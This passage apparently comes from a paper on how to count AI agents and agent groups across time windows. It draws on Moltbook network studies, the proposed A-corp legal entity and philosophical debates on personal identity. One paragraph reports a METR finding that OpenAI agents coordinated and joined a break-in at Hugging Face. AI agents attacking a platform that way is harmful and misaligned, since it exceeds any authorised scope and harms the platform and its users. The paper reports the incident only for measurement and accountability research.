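The proposal calls for stable and persistent goals but doesn't say how long they have to last. The required time depends on the purpose of the count. If an engineer wants to know why the network settings changed, the relevant goals are those that lasted for the twenty-minute job. At that scale, copies with different subtasks might count as separate agents. For deterrence, the goals have to last until a penalty would take effect, which is three months later in the example. A fine at that point wouldn't deter a temporary Qwen agent whose only goal ends with the job, but it could deter a permanent assistant that still needs money and computing power.

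A single action isn't enough to identify a goal. An agent that books a flight to Istanbul may want to go there specifically, or may only want to complete any booking. The analyst has to observe enough choices to distinguish the two, and an agent that lasts only a few minutes may not make that many.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that avoids the need to measure goals. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and it would act through digital keys. The AI in charge could let one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100, and the law would attribute both copies' actions to the same A-corp. A court could then count registered A-corps without knowing how many instances each one used.

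They expect each A-corp to become a coherent agent. The AIs in control would want to share power only with AIs that have the same goals, because others could waste the A-corp's resources. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. This argument is plausible, but A-corps don't exist yet, so it hasn't been tested. Selection would also take time, so a new A-corp could contain several conflicting agents while the register showed only one.

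The number of agents in a group can depend on whether they are counted by communication or by joint action. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Counting by goals could give a total as low as one, if all the participants shared an aim and didn't care which of them achieved it.

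### Groups on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, provides much larger records. Agents post and comment in topic areas called submolts, while humans are only supposed to watch. Researchers can't be sure that an AI runs every account, because the platform did little or nothing to check this in its first days.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from the first twelve days, 28 January to 8 February, covering 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 active accounts. It built one network linking any two accounts that had posted in the same submolt, and another linking each commenter to the author of the post.

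| Link between accounts | Accounts | Method | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the same submolt | 10,191 | connected components | 215 |
| Same, strongest tenth of links only | 9,999 | modularity, γ = 2 | 79 |
| Same, without submolts of over 100 members | 804 | modularity, γ = 1 | 99 |
| Same, 100 best-connected accounts only | 100 | modularity, γ = 1 | 5 |
| Comment on the other's post | 14,067 | connected components | 9 |
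| Same | 14,067 | modularity, γ = 2 | 56 |
| Same | 14,067 | components that follow the direction of comments | 11,504 |

All seven counts describe the same twelve days. In the last row, a component is a set of accounts that can all reach one another by following comments from commenter to author. The largest component contains 18.2% of the accounts, and nearly all the other components are single accounts. Comments went mostly in one direction, so few accounts could both reach others and be reached by them.

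The submolt network has about 32 million links, mainly because so many accounts posted in one large submolt, m/general. Price and colleagues reduced the effect of large submolts by giving each link within a submolt of k members a weight of 1/(k − 1), so that every member receives a total weight of 1 from that submolt, whatever its size. A memory shared by unrelated teams creates the same problem, and an analyst could weight the links through it in the same way. But even after Price and colleagues weighted the links and removed the weaker ones, the largest group had 7,291 accounts, while the median group had four.

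Price and colleagues chose γ = 2 because the default value of 1 gave a few very large groups. They recommend that future studies try a range of values. The figures 79 and 56 each come from a single value of γ, and no one has yet tested how they change across a range.

The twelve-day window is also about 7,000 times as long as the median time between an account's first and last recorded action, which was 2.48 minutes. Two accounts that each posted once in the same submolt, a week apart, are linked in the submolt network even if neither saw the other's post. The median doesn't show how long the agents ran, since 46.3% of accounts had only one recorded action and therefore a lifespan of zero. But 76.4% of accounts were active for less than a day, so matching groups by their members over several days would leave out most accounts.

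Price and colleagues also report 168 components in the submolt network for the period before 4 February, compared with 215 over the full twelve days. The number of accounts increased proportionally more, from 5,472 to 10,191. As in the influence campaigns, a longer window included more active units.

The method of finding groups also had a large effect on the number found in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used a record up to 4 February to link 22,021 accounts through comments and replies. One method, in which accounts repeatedly adopt the most common label among their neighbours, found 18 communities. Another, which merges groups as long as this raises modularity, found 109. The paper interprets the 18 as broad communities and the 109 as smaller ones inside them. That may be right, but the counts alone don't show that each of the 109 fits within one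 of the 18.

The differences between the two studies' counts combine the effects of period, coverage, link rule and method, so they cannot be attributed to window length alone. The record of Li, Ma and colleagues covers fewer days than the twelve-day record of Price and colleagues but contains 122,438 posts, about six times as many. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, while one post in the data of Li, Ma and colleagues had 20,209 comments.

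The link rule probably also explains part of the difference in reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways. Reciprocity was about 1% in the twelve-day comment network and 12.9% in the network with replies. If an author replies to someone who commented on a post, only the second network shows contact in both directions. Reciprocity also depends on window length, since an answer that comes on a later day counts only in a longer window. With the link rule of Price and colleagues, the median for single days was 0.45%, about half the figure for the whole period.

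In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) tested whether the groups could be a by-product of a few very active accounts. They pooled all comments and replies up to the morning of 2 February into a network of 17,417 accounts, then rewired the links at random while keeping each account's number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network had higher modularity than the rewired ones, and its communities were more equal in size. This is good evidence that the comments contain real groupings, but because the network pools the whole period, the test can't show whether those groups existed at the same time or one after another.

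Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used two kinds of time window to count influential accounts rather than groups. They built one network for each day and another that kept growing from the first day. In each network, they ranked accounts with PageRank, which gives high scores to accounts that receive attention from other high-scoring accounts, and counted those above the largest gap in the ranking. The count stayed below ten with both kinds of window, but the accounts at the top varied from day to day. An analyst who compared only the counts could have wrongly concluded that the same accounts stayed at the top.

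### Whether Moltbook accounts have stable goals

Moltbook also offers a rough test of how long an account behaves coherently. For each account with at least ten posts, Li, Li and Zhou compared the average meaning of the earlier half of its posts with that of the later half. Most accounts changed only modestly, and the most active ones changed least.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared what accounts posted with the interests in their profiles. For accounts active for at least seven days, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Pairing profiles at random with other accounts' posts gave a median of 0.491. By the end of the week, profiles therefore matched their own accounts' posts about as closely as they matched other accounts' posts.

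The two results are compatible because an account can keep posting about the same subject without following its profile. An analyst who counts agents by their goals should therefore rely on their behaviour, not on the goals stated in their descriptions.

The accounts also seemed to have little influence on what others wrote. Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts before and after an account commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones, and the result was much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. A comment is therefore weak evidence of influence, and a group of accounts linked by comments may not behave as a unit. Feng, Huang and colleagues did find one form of influence, in that early conflict in a discussion made later conflict more likely.

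Some groups of accounts may be closer to one agent than to several. Among the 100 best-connected accounts, Price and colleagues found 14 that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano and posted in nearly the same submolts. If agents are counted by shared goals, these accounts might count as one. But 14 separate owners who like Nano could have produced the same pattern, and we can't tell the two cases apart from public posts alone.

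### Data for a window sweep

The studies that counted communities on Moltbook used networks pooled over a single period, so they don't show how the number of communities changes with window length. An analyst could test this with the *MoltNet* data, which record the time of each action. The data cover 148,335 accounts from 27 January to 28 February 2026, with over 1 million posts and 3 million comments. The test could use nine window lengths from 1 to 10,000 minutes, each about three times the previous one. The longest is about a week, so the data would contain four complete windows of that length.

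On 9 February, accounts published 356,389 posts with commands for a token-trading system, or 96% of that day's posts. Short windows would confine this burst to a small part of the record, but any window of a week or more that included it would mix it with ordinary discussion. The analyst should therefore run the sweep with and without these posts.

Even then, the result would be a count of groups of accounts. To compare the other candidate units, or to follow teams like those of the coordinator, a log would need:

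- identifiers for the model, instance, session, account and process behind each action
- the start and stop time of every instance and process, and which unit started it
- the time of every message, assignment and permission, and of every reading and writing of shared memory
- the contents of messages or another record of states, for the individuality test
- repeated runs of the same task, with several changes of workers in each

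The recorded times have to be much more precise than the shortest lifespan, and the record has to be much longer than the longest window. For workers that last ten minutes, windows from 10 seconds to 100 minutes would span anything from a single exchange to ten successive teams. A record of ten hours would contain six of the longest windows and about 60 teams, enough to see whether the count of groups stays the same over some range of window lengths.

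## What a count that depends on the window means

A window sweep can produce one steady count, several or none. When the count changes with window length, an analyst can interpret the results in three ways. One window length might be right, and the counts from other lengths are errors. Each count might be true relative to its own window, as a speed is true relative to a frame of reference. Or the history of splits and mergers might be the real fact, and any single count only a summary of it.

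### One right window

Some systems seem to have a right window. In the earlier example of K, L, M and N, where each of two pairs had contact about once a minute and the tie between the pairs was very slow, the count stayed close to two for windows from 3 to 100 minutes. A six-second window would give a count of almost four, because usually neither pair would have had contact yet. It seems fair to call that count an error, since the window was too short to show pairs that existed.

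But a system with one more level has two steady counts. Suppose eight units form four pairs, each with contact once a minute. One tie joins the first two pairs and another joins the last two, each active once every 1,000 minutes. A single tie joins the two halves once every million minutes. With exponential waits, the expected number of components in a window of η minutes is

1 + 4e^(−η) + 2e^(−η/1,000) + e^(−η/1,000,000).

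| Window | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.0 |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 2.7 |
| 10,000 minutes (a week) | 2.0 |
| 1 million minutes (about 2 years) | 1.4 |
| 10 million minutes (19 years) | 1.0 |

The system's own rhythms produce both four and two, so there is a short list of counts instead of one. Someone who believes in a right window could accept the list and treat only the averages between steady ranges, such as 2.7, as artefacts.

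This weaker version doesn't help when there is no steady range, as in the Qatar campaign, where the count rose from 1.6 to 525.7 without levelling off. The example log makes it hard to accept that such a system has no definite groups, because the log's number of components never levels off, whereas modularity gives four groups at every window length from 2 to 12 minutes. Whether the log has a right window therefore depends on the grouping method, which isn't part of the system. The two units that swap bits are another difficult case, because their count alternates between one and two as the lag increases.

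### Counts relative to a window

A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second moves at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

Counts of groups are harder to convert. If groups are connected components, a single contact makes a link, and short side-by-side windows exactly fill a long one, then two units are in the same long-window group whenever a chain of short-window groups with shared members connects them. Applying this rule requires lists of members, not just counts. In the example log, minutes 4–6 and minutes 7–9 contain two groups each, and the six minutes together contain one. If the same two groups had appeared in both windows, the six minutes would have contained two. The rule also works in only one direction,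 because a single group in a 12-minute window doesn't show which groups the shorter windows contained. Readers therefore can't work out the other counts from one published count.

The usual reason for preferring one window's count to another's is that some windows predict better. Suppose news starts with A in the example log and can cross only one contact per minute. After one minute, it has reached only B. Within six minutes, it has reached B, C and D and nobody else, whichever of the first seven minutes it starts in. So the pair A–B, which most one-minute windows show, predicts exactly who has the news after one minute, and the group A–D, which most four-minute windows show, predicts exactly who has it after six.

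For each of these predictions, one group is objectively better than the other, but which group is better depends on how far ahead the analyst wants to predict. An analyst can therefore use prediction to rank windows only after choosing what to predict and how far ahead.

### The history instead of a number

Two groups at the end of a record might be halves of one earlier group, or they might never have had any contact. The count is the same in both cases, but a history of splits and mergers distinguishes them. Such a history can also avoid some forced choices, since Doubrovinski's genealogy lets an individual have two successors without treating either as the original.

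However, a history also depends on the windows. In the Polish website data, consecutive, non-overlapping 90-day windows gave no continuing groups, while overlapping 180-day windows gave 549 continuing events. Replacing the count with a history may therefore only move the problem from the number of groups to the number of events. The case for reporting a history is stronger when the record itself contains the events, as in a software log that lists when each process started and stopped. Even then, someone deciding how much computing capacity to rent needs a number, and a complete history doesn't always determine one.

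### Counting people who divide

In a well-known example of this, one person divides into two, each with all the memories and character of the original. Philosophers who discuss the case know exactly what happens and when, but they disagree about how many people it involves.

David Lewis proposed an answer in his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity". He regards a person as extended in time and made up of short-lived parts called stages. Gabriel Uzquiano's lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Survival and Identity*, define a person as a maximal aggregate of stages that are all psychologically continuous and connected with one another. "Maximal" means that the aggregate isn't part of a larger one of the same kind, so the 21st-century stages of someone born earlier don't make up a person on their own.

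When a person divides, there are two such aggregates, each containing all the stages before the division and one of the two sets of stages after it. Lewis (1983) explains in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that, on this view, there are two people all along, who share their early stages. To explain why there seems to be only one at first, Lewis counts by a weaker relation than identity. Two people are identical at a time if they share a stage at that time, so this count gives one person before the division and two after it.

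He defends this way of counting with an example. If two roads run together where a walker has to cross, it's natural to tell her that she has one road to cross. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, replies that counting is always by identity, and that the walker is asking about road segments. He imagines three roads on the way to a barn that join up miles away, so that they are really one road, but the walker still needs the answer "three".

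Sider also finds it preposterous that two people could be in a room where he seems to be alone. Groups raise the same problem of double counting. If two groups share all eight members before a split, an analyst who adds the two memberships gets 16 units instead of 8. Sider quotes Lewis, who excuses the odd description because people divide only in science fiction and philosophers' examples. Sider thinks that rarity makes no difference. Even if Lewis is right about people, his excuse doesn't apply to groups, which often split.

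In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that the person before the division is just like any other single person, and that Lewis counts two only because of what will happen later. He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. Lewis's way of counting is a practical problem for an analyst who monitors groups live, because today's count would depend on whether a group splits next week.

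Sider himself proposes the stage view, on which a person is a single momentary stage. "I was once a boy" is true of the present stage because an earlier stage, suitably related to it, was a boy. Before the division there is one stage and therefore one person, and afterwards there are two. The view therefore doesn't require two people to share a stage, or require us to count people by a special relation.

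The stage view has difficulty with questions about a period, such as how many people have sat in an office during the last hour. If time is continuous, an hour contains infinitely many stages, so the view seems to imply that infinitely many people sat there. Sider calls this objection difficult to answer and describes his reply as a partial retreat. He says that in such questions "person" refers to the long-lasting aggregates or to segments of them. He includes segments because someone who asks how many people exist during 1994 wouldn't want to count a person twice for dividing in 1995.

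Lewis and Sider therefore accept the same stages and aggregates but disagree about which of them the word "person" picks out. This supports the view that the history is the basic fact, because both can accept the complete history and still give different numbers. *Worms, Stages, and Sometimes Neither* (2025) goes further and argues that "person" can refer to a stage, a segment or a whole aggregate, depending on the context. For a patient who divides at a medical facility on a day with no other patients, the paper argues that two patients were there that day, because there were two maximal segments, which overlapped before the division. But it reports that students gave conflicting answers about whether the original patient survives, and concludes that such cases have no natural answer and so can't be evidence for or against its view. It notes that the philosopher Sarah Moss thinks they do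 have natural answers.

### A group that splits halfway through a window

These views also lead to different answers for groups. Suppose eight units form one group in minutes 1–6 and two groups of four in minutes 7–12, and each smaller group is continuous with the original.

| Way of counting | Minute 3 | Minute 9 | All 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, by identity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lewis, by identity at a time | 1 | 2 | no answer without choosing a time |
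| Sider, by stages | 1 | 2 | infinitely many |
| Sider, after the retreat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The split ends the old group and starts two new ones | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The two halves together are still the old group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connected components | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Parfit considers versions of all three answers, one, two and three, for people. He starts with three, the original person and two new ones, and rejects the suggestion that the result is one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Counting connected components over the whole period also gives one, but for a different reason. The pooled window includes the contacts from the first six minutes, which link all eight units whatever happens later.

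The infinite count in the table becomes finite if stages have some duration, but it then depends on how long they last. One-minute stages give a count of 6 + 12 = 18, and two-minute stages give 9. Lewis allows stages to last for a short time but leaves open how long, so his stages have the same problem as snapshots. A four-minute stage covering minutes 5–8 would include both the original group and its two halves.

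An analyst who matches groups by shared members chooses between these answers by setting a threshold, perhaps without noticing. With six-minute windows, the original group has a Jaccard overlap of 4/8, or 0.5, with each half. At a threshold of 0.4, both halves count as continuing the original, which gives two overlapping histories, as on Lewis's view. At 0.6, neither half does, so there are three separate groups. If the group instead splits into six units and two, the overlaps are 0.75 and 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, the group of six then counts as the original and the group of two counts as new.

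Lewis's count can be even higher if a merger comes first. In the four-minute windows of the example log, A–D and E–H merge and then separate. If a chain of overlapping groups is enough for continuity, there are four histories, as there were with a low matching threshold. If every two stages of a group must also share members directly, there are only two, A–D and E–H. Parfit makes the same distinction for people, calling the chain continuity and the direct relation connectedness. Counting by identity at a time gives two, one and two groups in the three windows under either definition.

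Sider admits that some sentences cause trouble even after his retreat, because they mix two senses of a word. For the group that splits, one such sentence is "The record contains finitely many groups, and no two of them ever have the same members at the same time." If "group" means a long-lasting group, there are two, but they have the same members until minute 6. If it means a momentary group, no two coincide, but there are infinitely many. The whole sentence is therefore true in neither sense. An analyst who reports counts for both a moment and a period should say what "group" means in each.

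### What better measurement can settle

Two analysts who disagree about a count can ask whether a complete record of the system would settle the disagreement. If so, they have too little data. Otherwise, they may be using a vague concept or answering different questions.

Better measurement can remove a disagreement that comes from too little data, but measuring the same thing more precisely may not be enough. If units have too few contacts per stay to reveal their groups, finer time stamps don't help, and the analyst needs another kind of evidence, such as the contents of messages. In the bit-swap example, a faster instrument can reveal a swap that a slower one misses, but the count will still depend on the lag, whatever else is measured.

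When the concept is vague, the analysts may agree on every fact. After four steps, the group of ten that replaces one original member at each step has an overlap of 0.43 with its original membership. Both analysts know who left and when, but they disagree about whether it is still the same group. Parfit points out that connectedness between stages comes in degrees while identity is all or nothing, so analysts need a threshold to turn a degree of connectedness into a yes-or-no judgment about identity.

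*Worms, Stages, and Sometimes Neither* describes a treatment of vagueness that analysts could borrow. The philosopher Katherine Hawley suggested it for present-tense statements such as "Tia is sitting", which take time to say, so no single moment is clearly the present. Such a statement is true if it holds for every moment that could count as the present, false if it holds for none of them, and otherwise neither. If any matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable, then it's true that the group is the same after two steps, when the overlap is 0.67, and false after seven, when it is 0.18. After four steps the overlap falls within the range of reasonable thresholds, so the claim is neither true nor false. Analysts can find such cases by measuring the overlap, but they can settle them only by adopting a convention.

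Sometimes both analysts are right because they are answering different questions. The 2025 paper gives the example of a baseball pitcher who faced nine players over 35 turns at bat. Either number can answer the question "How many batters did the pitcher face?" The counts of ten, four, three and one for the coordinator and its nine workers differed for the same reason. Analysts can resolve this kind of disagreement by stating the question they are answering, but not by collecting more data.

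An analyst could defend any count by choosing a suitable question afterwards. Moss raises a similar objection to letting context decide what "person" means. She argues that if nothing independent fixes what the context contributes, the theory's fit with people's judgments is no longer strong evidence for it. The paper replies that the wording of a question usually shows which events matter, such as turns at bat or visits to a waiting room. An analyst can reduce the risk of choosing a question to suit the count by writing the question down before running the sweep.

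Analysts could disagree in all three ways about the message between D and E at minute 7 of the example log. They may disagree about whether it passed on a task that changed what the other group did, which is a question about data that a record of the message's contents could help answer. It is vague whether one message is enough to make eight units a single group. And if one analyst wants the number of groups at minute 7 and another wants the number over the whole 12 minutes, they can report different numbers without contradicting each other.
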